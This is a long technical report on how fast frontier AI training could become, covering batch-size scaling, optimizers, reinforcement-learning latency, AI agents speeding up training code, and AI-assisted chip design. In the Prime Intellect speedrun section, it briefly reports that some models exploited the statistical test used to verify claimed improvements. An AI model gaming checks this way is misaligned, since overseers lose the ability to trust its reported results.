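Zhang, Morwani and colleagues, in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024), varied model size and the amount of data separately and found that the critical batch size depends mainly on the amount of data and hardly at all on the number of weights. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues at the chip company Cerebras reached the same conclusion in *Power Lines* (2025), using a different training setup and hundreds of small models. In both studies, the critical batch size grew roughly with the square root of the number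 of training tokens. A run with 100 times as much data could therefore use batches about ten times as large and need only ten times as many steps.

When Epoch AI put Zhang and colleagues' result into its model, the point at which utilization starts to fall in a three-month run rose from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The gain is smaller for short runs, because a run that has to finish sooner is smaller, uses less data and so has a smaller critical batch size. By Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's general formula, the limit then depends on the time allowed to the power of about 2.5, so going from three months to three days lowers it by a factor of about 5,000, to roughly 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is thirty times the original H100 figure but still short of Astra.

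In *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), Merrill, Arora and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI measured how the critical batch size changes during a single run. They took saved copies of two partly trained OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, and trained each copy for 2 billion more tokens at different batch sizes. The critical batch size was the largest that did no noticeable harm. It was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and then levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or about 17 million tokens.

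Merrill and colleagues then retrained the smaller model, starting with a small batch and doubling it twice as the critical size rose. The result was slightly better than the original model and took 43% fewer steps. But they say it is unclear whether the levelling off is compatible with square-root growth. If batches of about 17 million tokens are a lasting limit for ordinary methods, larger datasets will help much less than Epoch AI's calculation implies.

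The optimizer is the rule that turns the corrections into changes in the weights, and a different one may raise the ceiling. Most developers have used AdamW, which adjusts each weight separately. Newer optimizers such as Muon and SOAP treat a whole matrix of weights as a unit and account for how its rows and columns vary together. *Muon* (2025) reports that the Muon optimizer needs 10–15% fewer tokens than AdamW to reach the same performance, and that this advantage persists or grows as batches get larger.

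The largest test so far comes from Nvidia. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained mixture-of-experts models with up to 72 billion weights. They found that Muon and SOAP still worked well with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW got worse. When they trained a 30-billion-weight model on 3 trillion tokens with Muon, raising the batch from 25 million to 75 million tokens changed its average scores in coding, mathematics and common sense by about a point or less.

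Mixture-of-experts models may be especially suited to very large batches. If the router sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, each expert processes only about 3% of the batch, so its share is modest even when the full batch is enormous. The parts of the model that all tokens share must still handle the full batch.

Under Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's standard assumptions, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would use batches of about 16 million tokens. Raising the batch size to 100 million tokens would increase the efficient limit nearly fortyfold. By a rough calculation, that would make a three-day run of almost Astra's size possible even on H100 nodes.

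However, Khona and colleagues tested these methods only up to about 5 × 10²² FLOP, a twenty-thousandth of Astra's run. Large batches also caused problems that hadn't appeared in smaller tests. For example, the standard version of SOAP reused slightly outdated information about the corrections, which was harmless in small models but made an 8-billion-weight model fail to train. The team fixed this by updating the information at every step, which takes more computation. Both optimizers also need whole weight matrices in one place, which makes them harder to spread over many GPUs.

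Researchers still disagree about how to define the critical batch size. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) points out that they often look for a bend in a graph of steps against batch size, but that the graph can have several bends or no meaningful one. Bergsma and colleagues place the critical size where training takes twice the minimum data, while Zhang and colleagues place it where training takes only 20% more. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) distinguishes the critical batch size from the *optimal* one, which gives the best final model for a fixed amount of data. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) proposes a new formula that accounts for both, and warns that the largest batch a cluster can handle may be a poor choice.

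This work suggests that the original formula's figure of 4 million tokens is too low for a frontier run. Developers can probably already go several times higher, though nobody has published a test near the scale of a frontier model.

### Shallower models and new ways of learning

A model with half as many layers has half as many multiplications to do one after another, so a run can be four times as large before it hits the wall. To keep the same number of weights, the developer makes each layer wider, which also gives the GPUs larger matrices to share.

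Little is known about how much this would reduce performance. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used the models in the 2022 Chinchilla paper to estimate how depth usually grows with size, and found that a model with ten times as many weights had a little under twice as many layers. But this only describes what one group of researchers built. Epoch AI cites experiments in which researchers removed up to half of the middle layers from finished models with little loss of performance. That suggests finished models don't need all their layers, but they may still need them during training.

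A developer could also break the Chinchilla rule and train a larger model on less text, which would take fewer steps. Epoch AI rejects this way around the wall because the developer would get a less capable model for the same computation. That objection is strong when computation is scarce, but in this scenario AI has made chips much better. If computation were plentiful and time were short, it would be reasonable to waste some computation to finish sooner.

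Bergsma and colleagues calculate that the best combination of model size and amount of training text depends on what determines the training time. If it depends on the total computation divided by the batch size, as it does with data parallelism, smaller models trained on more text are often faster because they can use larger batches. Larger models trained on less text are faster if only the number of steps matters. That is roughly the situation close to the latency wall, although larger models usually also have more layers, which make each step take longer.

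The most radical way to shorten training is a learning method that needs fewer steps. Optimizers that use full information about how the corrections change as the weights change could take much larger steps, but working out that information for billions of weights is normally impractical. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubted in 2024 that such methods would ever be usable for frontier training. Muon and SOAP capture a little of this information and are still practical to run, so that doubt already looks somewhat too strong. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also say that their limits can't rule out unexpected changes in how models learn.

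A singularity-level AI would have the most room to shorten training by changing how models learn. The latency wall applies to models that process text layer by layer and learn by correcting all their weights together, thousands or millions of times in a row. No physical law requires a model to learn that way. But finding a better method would be an advance in algorithms and wouldn't depend on the AI's skill at designing chips.

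### Waiting for reinforcement learning

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's model covers pretraining only. Reinforcement learning adds the time that the model spends attempting tasks, which extra chips don't shorten.

Writing is slower than reading for a language model. During pretraining, a model can process all the tokens in a document together because the text already exists, but it has to write its own attempts one token at a time. With 100 layers, two multiplications per layer and 9 microseconds for each, a token takes at least 1.8 milliseconds, so the model can write no more than about 560 tokens per second. (Developers can raise this by having a small, fast model guess several tokens ahead and the large one check them together.)

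In a hypothetical programming task, the model writes 200,000 tokens, which takes six minutes at that speed, and waits another 14 minutes for programs and tests to run. If reinforcement learning requires 1,000 consecutive rounds of attempts and updates, it takes almost 14 days. Cutting the latency to a tenth would save less than four days, because the programs and tests would take as long as before. This training starts from a pretrained model, so its duration adds to the three days for pretraining.

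More GPUs would let the model make more attempts in each round, which might reduce the number of rounds. Returns would probably diminish, as they do with larger batches in pretraining. The developer could also avoid waiting for the slowest attempts by starting new ones in the meantime and training the model on each as it finishes. But the model would then learn partly from attempts by older versions of itself. If those versions are too old, their attempts contain mistakes the model no longer makes and lack the ones it has started making.

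The problem gets worse as the tasks get longer. If a task takes a full day, a three-day run has time for only three successive rounds in which the model attempts a task and learns from the outcome. Faster tools and simulations would shorten some of these tasks. A developer could also update the model using scores for unfinished work, if those scores predicted the final result well. Reliable early scores would be hard to get for a task such as designing a better training method, because a promising idea may fail only when someone tries it on a large model.

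## Experiments: AI systems speeding up training code and methods

AI systems already try to improve training methods, mostly on models small enough to train in minutes. Some of the speedups are very large. How much they would shorten a frontier run depends on how well people had already optimized the code and whether methods that work on small models still work on much larger ones.

### Anthropic's training-speed test

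Anthropic gives each model it releases the same task of making the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. The released model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Anthropic sets the goal in advance, and the faster code must pass the same correctness checks as the original.

In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

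The comparison between the two Claude models is informative because both started from the same code. The 52-times speedup means much less on its own. Anthropic warns that it depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and warns against reading it as a real-world training speedup. The human comparison also stops at a 4-times speedup, so we can't tell from it how long a person would need to reach 52 times, or whether a person could.

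A frontier run has far less slack. At 40% utilization, faster code for the same arithmetic can speed it up at most 2.5 times, whereas code that becomes 52 times as fast in this way must have started below 2% utilization. (Less precise numbers, which chips process faster, can raise the ceiling, but developers of large models already use them.)

### The nanoGPT speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The model has 124 million weights, and a run succeeds when the model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, falls to 3.28.

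METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the contest's history. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors cut the training time on eight H100s from 45 minutes to 86 seconds, a 31-fold speedup. Most of the speedup came from catching up with existing research. Techniques that contributors took directly from papers or software libraries sped up training 6.7-fold, adaptations of existing ideas a further 3-fold, and ideas invented for the contest only a further 1.6-fold.

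*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao et al., 2025) found that leading models struggled to reproduce the contest's known improvements, even with detailed hints. By March 2026, four of the 77 records credited an AI agent alongside a human. METR rated none of the four as a deep idea, though one agent noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months.

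The largest public experiment followed in August 2026. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs in which 18 models worked on the contest with no human help. Prime Intellect, which provides computing power for AI, used a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of minutes. Fewer steps would also shorten a frontier model's training. The winning changes were mostly to the optimizer and to how the size of the updates varies during training.

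Each agent had eight H200 GPUs and a training script that needed 3,290 steps. The best human result at the time was 2,600 steps. The agent had information that a better method existed but no internet access to look it up. To claim an improvement, the agent had to train the model eight times, and the average loss had to beat the target by a margin that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand attempts. Prime Intellect added such rules because some models in earlier experiments had exploited the statistical test.

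Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists the best run for each model. These are the top seven, with the older GPT-5.5 for comparison:

| Model | Developer | Steps after 24 hours | Final steps | Gap to human record closed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 |
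| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | OpenAI | 3,100 | 3,058 | 33.6% | 3.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 3,120 | 3,105 | 26.8% | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 |

Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap to the human record by reducing the number of steps by 17%, but even matching the record would have reduced it by only 21%. If Fable 5's method worked equally well on a frontier model and each step took as long as before, a 100-day run would take 83 days. Progress also slowed quickly, with Fable 5 eliminating 280 steps in the first day and needing more than a week to eliminate another 284.

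These are also best results rather than averages, because Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models and continued only the most promising one after about a day. At that point, two runs by the same model typically differed by 54 steps, so small differences in the table mean little, though Fable 5's final lead is much larger than 54 steps.

Nearly all the models found the same winning ideas, and the better models mainly ran better experiments. They repeated tests that had borderline results with different random seeds, went back to rejected ideas after the rest of the method had changed, and removed parts that no longer helped. Grok 4.5 twice discarded a useful idea because of bugs in its own code. No run produced a fundamentally new method, and Prime Intellect can't tell whether that is due to the contest or to a real limit of the models.

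### Starting from code that people have already optimized

Prime Intellect's agents started from a method that people had already beaten. In July 2026, METR (2026) came closer to a frontier developer's situation by starting its agents from a recent record of 85.56 seconds, which already included almost two years of improvements.

From interviews with two prolific contributors, METR first estimated that further progress without AI would take about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each additional 1%. It then calculated an "expenditure horizon" for each agent, the budget at which a person would achieve as much as the agent. The agent is the better buy only below that budget.

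The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,000. At METR's price for human work, $3,000 buys an improvement of a little over 1%. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came from picking out lucky runs and vanished when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements. METR thinks the contest's maintainer would accept only about 70% of the changes from even the best models.

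METR suggests that agents are good at finding certain kinds of improvement and fall behind once those run out. Its setup was inefficient, with experiments making up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, but METR doubts that cheaper experiments would have raised the maximum speedup much. The test also left out people working with AI, who might do considerably better than people or agents alone.

An earlier experiment found gains of a similar size. According to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 spent two weeks in May on the step-counting contest. They did about 10,000 training runs, using about 14,000 GPU-hours. Opus set a record of 2,930 steps, 2% below the human record of 2,990.

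GPT-5.5 also beat the human record in May, yet in August it reached only 3,234. It had much less computing time in August, but it also couldn't look at other people's entries, which it had probably relied on a good deal in May. A singularity-level AI working beyond the human frontier would have no such entries to draw on.

### AlphaEvolve and other production systems

Google has used AI to improve code that trains its frontier models. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which Gemini models propose changes to a program, automated tests score each version, and the most promising versions become the basis for further proposals. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications in one of Gemini's kernels, the small programs that carry out individual operations on a chip. This made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

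Amdahl's law explains the difference between the 23% kernel speedup and the 1% saving in training time. A kernel that is 23% faster finishes in 81% of the original time, which saves 19%. If that saving amounts to 1% of the whole run, the kernel originally took up only about 5% of it, and even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. Alexander Novikov, a researcher at DeepMind, gave the same two figures in VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve* and said the team looked for critical pieces where a speedup would have the most impact.

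A 1% cut in training time takes one day off a 100-day run. An AI would have to improve nearly all of the kernels to get a large speedup from them. *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports that a system at Meta made kernels 1.5 to 2 times as fast on production workloads. If an AI doubled the speed of kernels that take up 70% of a training run, the run would be about 1.5 times as fast. The remaining 30% (perhaps mostly waiting for data) would then take up almost half of the shorter run.

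AlphaEvolve also cut the engineering time needed to optimize a kernel from weeks to days, and KernelEvolve cut it from weeks to hours. That shortens development even when the training run itself takes almost as long as before.

Some companies have gained much more from AlphaEvolve. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update from May, reports that the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and that the chemistry software company Schrödinger made the training and use of its models of atomic forces about 4 times as fast. The update gives no new figure for Gemini. The most likely explanation for the larger gains is that Klarna and Schrödinger had more room for improvement than Google, which trains some of the largest models in the world and so has a strong reason to tune its code.

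METR's agents, Prime Intellect's agents and AlphaEvolve all achieved gains of about 1% or 2% on well-optimized code. If such gains continued, they would compound, and a run that got 1% faster every day would be 38 times as fast after a year. But METR's agents saw diminishing returns within days, and better code alone can't make a frontier run more than about 2.5 times as fast.

### How fast methods improve

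Algorithmic efficiency has no such limit, because a better method reduces the amount of arithmetic training requires. Estimates of how fast it improves vary widely, partly because they measure different things.

At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates algorithmic progress at about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held constant. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, an older analysis of 231 models, found that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved every eight months, or 2.8-fold progress a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates 4-fold to 8-fold a year, depending on the model family and calculation method, with confidence intervals as wide as 1 to 10. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess of about 4-fold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

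The highest of these estimates comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. It estimates how quickly the computation needed to reach a capability level falls after a model first reaches that level. The result depends on how much weight each level receives, and the author chose the weights subjectively.

Anson Ho reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and called it "pretty shoddy". His best guess is a 10-fold improvement a year, with an 80% chance that it is between 2-fold and 50-fold. Unlike most estimates, his includes post-training.

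Cutting the hypothetical 116-day run to three days requires a 39-fold gain. With gains of 1.6-fold a year and no better chips, that would take nearly eight years. At 3-fold a year it would take a little over three years, at 10-fold about 19 months, and at 60-fold less than 11 months. These figures are for retraining a model of today's ability, not training a better one.

Ho thinks that much of this progress comes from better data, including text from other AI models, rather than from better algorithms. He points out that DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at 10-fold a year it would be about a million times as efficient, yet the two models don't look that different. One way to use another model's output is distillation, in which a developer trains a model to imitate a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's performance with 3% of the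 computation.

Distillation makes it much cheaper to train a model close to an existing one. It is less useful at the frontier, where no stronger model exists to imitate. The fastest rates of catching up to existing models therefore probably overstate how quickly the cost of training a new frontier model falls.

### Whether small-scale gains carry over

Some methods become more valuable as models grow. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, the gain is in the thousands.

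Nearly all of the projected gain at that scale comes from the switch to Transformers and from the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size against data. The innovations whose benefit didn't depend on scale contributed only a factor of 2.6 combined. The projection is a bold extrapolation, since the experiments went no further than 10¹⁸ FLOP. If it is roughly right, an AI that tests its ideas only on tiny models could overlook its most valuable ideas. It would need large, slow experiments to find them, which training in days was partly supposed to avoid.

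Other ideas work only at small scale. Magic, a company that builds AI for programming, used the nanoGPT speedrun to test ideas quickly and found that many improvements to tiny models didn't help big ones. In Anthropic's safety research, Claude agents did far better than two human researchers on the problem of having a weak model supervise a stronger one, but the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

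Muon is the best example of a speedrun idea that carried over to large models. It first appeared in the contest's third record, and the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted it. But a person came up with it, and METR's review of the first 77 records found no comparable idea from an AI.

Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports much larger savings. By the company's own measurements, its method matches the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about a fiftieth of the computation. Magic attributes this to tens of changes to the model's structure, optimizer, training objective and data. It then spent about $4 million training a model with ten times as much computation, and that model outperformed any open base model on Magic's tests of text prediction.

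A 50-fold saving would be more than enough to cut 116 days to three, but there are good reasons not to apply it to a frontier run. Magic's largest model used around 10²⁴ FLOP, about a thousandth of GPT-6 Astra's probable total. Its advantage over DeepSeek V4 Pro also varied by subject, from 21-fold on mathematics papers to 127-fold on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Magic prioritised programming and AI research over subjects such as local news, so some of the saving comes from training a more specialised model.

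The comparison also covers only open models. Magic couldn't test the base models behind Claude, Gemini or GPT, and their developers may already have found many of the same efficiency gains. Magic estimates that Meta's Muse Spark is 3.3 times as efficient as Kimi K2. Magic's results are good evidence that published training methods can still be improved a lot, but weaker evidence about how much OpenAI or Anthropic could still improve theirs.

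### OpenAI's pretraining figures

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It gives rare data on the company's own progress, in the form of the log-perplexity of its base models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each correct next token, so lower is better (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

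GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a more recent model about 0.76. A score of 0.91 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of 40%, and 0.76 means 47%. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics once the company upgraded to the model that scored 0.76.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz observes that the score barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards. OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration in 2026 to long-term research and investment in computation, and a smaller part to automation. It adds that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

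We can't work out from the scores how much less computation a given model now needs. Raschka wants them plotted against training FLOP, because without that nobody outside OpenAI can separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger runs. OpenAI measured the scores on its own code, and a change in how software splits text into tokens can shift the score even if the model is no better. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. Microsoft has since tested its MAI-2 base model on the same data with the same tokens and got 0.819, close to GPT-5.6 Sol.

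Pachocki thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the one OpenAI saw in mathematics, is conceivable as soon as 2027. He notes that deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does, but also that its researchers have often missed simple insights for years. If he is right, AI could soon contribute much more than the 1% or 2% that agents have gained on already optimized code. But unlike a new theorem, which a proof checker can confirm without any training run, a new pretraining method has to be shown to work on large models.

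## Case records: chips designed with AI, from design to data centre

A better training method can run on chips the developer already owns, but somebody has to manufacture a better chip before it can train anything. AI has quickly become good at parts of chip design, but in the best-documented case, design takes only about a third of the time from first concept to large-scale production.

### From an idea to a working chip

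Architects first decide how many arithmetic units a chip should have, how much memory it needs and how its parts should exchange data. Engineers then write the logic in a hardware description language. This code, called RTL, looks like software but describes circuits that all operate at the same time. Other engineers verify the RTL by simulating it and comparing its behaviour with a trusted reference model.

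In physical design, software places the circuits on the chip and routes the wires between them. Engineers rework the layout and the RTL until every signal arrives within one tick of the chip's clock. The design work ends at tape-out, when they send the finished layout to the factory.

The factory makes a set of masks, which work rather like stencils, and uses them to build up circuits on silicon wafers one layer at a time. A packaging line then joins each AI chip to stacks of fast memory called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Engineers test the first samples in the lab for faults. If they find a serious one, they have to correct the design, buy new masks and wait for another batch. If the samples work, the factory increases production, technicians install the chips in racks, and programmers write the kernels that models need.

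Krishna, Krishna and Chin (*Design Conductor*, 2026) estimate that bringing a leading-edge chip design to market usually takes 18 to 36 months, involves hundreds of engineers and costs well over $400 million. Verification often accounts for more than half of the spending, because a software update can't repair a faulty circuit.

### Jalapeño's nine months

OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom unveiled Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, in June 2026. OpenAI (2026) said the chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which the company believes is a record for a high-performance chip of this kind. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* puts the typical time at 18 to 24 months.

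The time saved depends on the starting point used. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report on OpenAI's talk at a chip conference, counts the nine months from the first RTL and dates the architecture concept to late 2024. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an article for the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, count about 16 months from the first hiring in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* says that such chips normally take two to three years from concept to tape-out. Measured the same way, Jalapeño took about a year, still at least twice as fast as usual.

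OpenAI's models helped engineers explore different versions of the circuits and measure and verify them faster. ServeTheHome reports that the team made major changes up to the day it froze the RTL. The models also shrank the arithmetic circuits. According to Shan and colleagues, AI made the matrix unit 10% smaller and the vector unit 8% smaller, though OpenAI later gave a figure of 13% for the vector unit.

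OpenAI hasn't published how much of the time saving came from AI, and other factors plausibly contributed. Tom's Hardware points out that Broadcom reuses much of its logic from one customer's chip to the next. Shan and colleagues credit AI with speeding up the work, but they also mention heavy spending, pragmatic design decisions and a very strong team. OpenAI also had no older chips or software to stay compatible with.

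A second example is OpenAI's work with AMD, which had an established design team. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models had achieved gains of up to 14% on AMD's flagship GPU design and made a year's progress in under five months. Some of the changes have already gone to manufacturing.

### What happened after tape-out

Shan and colleagues wrote in late August 2026 that OpenAI had spent only three months testing actual chips, which suggests that samples arrived around May. OpenAI's timeline, as ServeTheHome describes it, shows its coding system Codex running on the chip in early 2026. Fabrication and packaging therefore took about three to six months.

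In August, OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) said the chip was still in production qualification and that deployment would begin by the end of the year. A revised version was already in the factory. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reported that OpenAI expected only a limited number of systems in 2026. Production will increase gradually during 2027, with most of the output due at the end of the year.

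This table combines those dates. The last column is a judgement based on the cases so far.

| Stage | Jalapeño's dates | Duration | Has AI design shortened it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Late 2024 to about February 2025 | A few months | Probably |
| Logic design, verification and layout | About February to November 2025 | 9 months | Yes |
| Wafer fabrication and packaging | November 2025 to between early 2026 and May | 3 to 6 months | No sign of it |
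| Testing and qualification | Until about the end of 2026 | 7 to 10 months | Perhaps slightly |
| Increasing production and installing systems | During 2027 | About 12 months | No sign of it |
| Software | Alongside testing | 2 months for three additional models | Yes |

Nvidia has far more experience making AI chips, and its Rubin GPU taped out in October 2025 and was beginning to ship ten months later, in August 2026. Jalapeño will have taken about 13 months to get from tape-out to its first deployment. AI helped OpenAI reach tape-out very quickly, but it evidently didn't make the later stages unusually short. In 2025, Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI might be building its own chip* relayed a report that OpenAI had wanted to roll out the chip in the second quarter of 2026 but the date had slipped to the third quarter at the earliest. The date has since slipped again.

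Software is the exception. With the help of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI got three open models running fast on Jalapeño within two months, although the models weren't in its original plans. For selected parts of one of them, AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code written by human experts. Shan and colleagues saw throughput more than double at some settings in under two weeks. Software faults are also easy to correct, so AI can try many versions on a real chip and keep the best.

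### An inference chip and a training run

Jalapeño is an inference chip, meaning it runs finished models. OpenAI says it will keep using chips from Nvidia and other suppliers for training, so the fastest chip project on record hasn't yet produced a chip that pretrains a frontier model.

Jalapeño could still shorten reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's tests, it wrote up to 700 tokens per second for a single user of the open model DeepSeek R1, against 169 on Nvidia's GB300 system. Neither used a small model to guess tokens ahead. In the hypothetical programming task from the discussion of reinforcement learning, each round involves writing 200,000 tokens and waiting 14 minutes for programs to run. At the tested speeds, a round would take 19 minutes on Jalapeño instead of 34, and 1,000 rounds would take 13 days instead of 23. Most of the remaining time would be spent waiting for programs.

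### Smaller chips with less human help

AI systems have designed much smaller chips almost on their own. In *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* (2023), an AI system generated a processor in under five hours by learning from examples of correct inputs and outputs. The researchers estimated that a human team would have needed about 5,000 hours of work. They had the chip manufactured, and it ran Linux about as fast as an Intel 80486SX, a processor from the early 1990s.

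In December 2025, Verkor, a chip-design company, gave its AI agents a 219-word specification for a simple processor. The agents wrote a design proposal, reviewed it, wrote the RTL and a test for each part, and compared the whole processor with a trusted simulator running the same programs. When their behaviour differed, the agents traced the error to its source. In one case, the processor was carrying out instructions it should have discarded after a jump to another part of the program. The agents then produced a layout and used its timing results to revise the RTL.

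After 12 hours they had a complete layout with a clock speed of 1.48 GHz and about the performance of a low-power Intel chip from 2011. Verkor did not report having the chip made. The layout used ASAP7, a set of design rules for research and teaching that doesn't match any real factory's process, so engineers would have to redo the layout before anyone could make the chip.

The agents sometimes reasoned about RTL as if its lines ran one after another, like ordinary software, and once concluded that fewer dependent lines of code would make the circuit faster. They eventually used the timing reports to correct these mistakes. They also needed a very exact specification. When Verkor left out the limit on clock cycles per instruction, they sometimes produced a significantly slower processor. Krishna and colleagues conclude that experienced architects must still guide the system, but expect teams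 working this way to tape out even the most complex chips in three to six months.

Five months after the first experiment, *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reported that newer models and better software let the agents handle tasks 80 times as large, and that human review had become the main bottleneck. Given a short description and the paper on a new compression method, the agents took 80 hours to design a circuit that compresses part of a language model's working memory. They laid the circuit out for an FPGA, a chip that engineers can rewire after manufacture, but tested it in simulation.

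The same paper describes a smaller job that is more relevant to training. The agents took about four hours to add circuits to a network switch so that it could sum the corrections from several GPUs as they passed through, which speeds up communication in a large run. They worked from several pages of detailed human instructions, which they did not have for the compression circuit, and tested the design on about 23,000 simulated packets of data.

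Architect Labs, a startup in Palo Alto, published the case closest to a complete AI accelerator. According to *Redwood* (2026), two human architects wrote a high-level specification, and an AI system produced everything below it, including the RTL, tests, formal proofs and software, in under two weeks. When the architects changed the specification, the system verified the new design and had it running on hardware in under 48 hours.

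That hardware was an AMD FPGA. The company measured Redwood on it at 250 MHz and used the results to project how a manufactured version would perform (Buntz, 2026, *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano*). Peddie, in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, calls the project "a prototype and a projection". The projected chip has 1.75 times the throughput of Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots, and uses about 47% less power. Nvidia has announced a successor for early 2027 with twice the performance of an upgraded version of that computer, so the projected chip may be behind by the time anyone could make it.

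*Redwood* also reports that every block of the design reached 95% coverage, meaning that tests exercised 95% of its listed features and situations. If the untested remainder contains a bug, an engineer can load a corrected design onto an FPGA. On a manufactured chip, the same bug may require new masks, which Krishna and colleagues price at over $30 million a set for TSMC's 2-nanometre process.

Tape-out no longer requires a large company. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person, working evenings and weekends with a group of AI agents, went from an empty code repository to tape-out in five weeks. The design went onto a shared manufacturing run, in which many small projects split the cost of the masks.

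All of these chips are tiny compared with one that could train a frontier model. Verkor's processor covers 2,809 square micrometres without its memory. By Tom's Hardware's estimate, Jalapeño's main die covers about 840 square millimetres, some 300,000 times as much. In five months, Verkor's agents went from that processor to a compression circuit that would take up 5.7 square millimetres on an older process, about 2,000 times the processor's area but still less than a hundredth of Jalapeño's. Large chips repeat the same blocks many times, which reduces the design work. But connecting the blocks, supplying them with power and verifying that they all work together gets harder with size. Verkor had too few servers to simulate its compression circuit with more than 64 tokens of text, whereas the models it is meant for handle many thousands.

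### AlphaChip and its critics

Google's AlphaChip is an older system that helped design chips that do train frontier models. It handles floorplanning, the step of physical design that sets where a chip's large blocks go. The system places the blocks one at a time, receives a score based on wire length and crowding, and uses reinforcement learning to improve its placements. Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google published the method in *Nature* in 2021 and reported layouts at least as good as those of human experts in under six hours. Sequoia Capital, an investor in their later company Ricursive Intelligence, says this cut the step from months to hours.

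Other researchers doubted the results. Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, reconstructed the method and reported in 2023 that a commercial tool and simulated annealing, a search technique from the 1980s, often did better. Igor Markov, of the design-software company Synopsys, argued that Google hadn't released enough data for anyone to check its claims. *Nature* attached a warning to the paper in 2023. After a further review, it removed the warning and published an addendum in 2024.

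Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that Kahng's team hadn't pretrained the system on other chips, even though learning from earlier designs was the main idea of the method. They wrote that the team had also given it much less computing power and hadn't trained it for long enough. They added that Google had used AlphaChip in several generations of its TPUs, the chips on which it trains Gemini.

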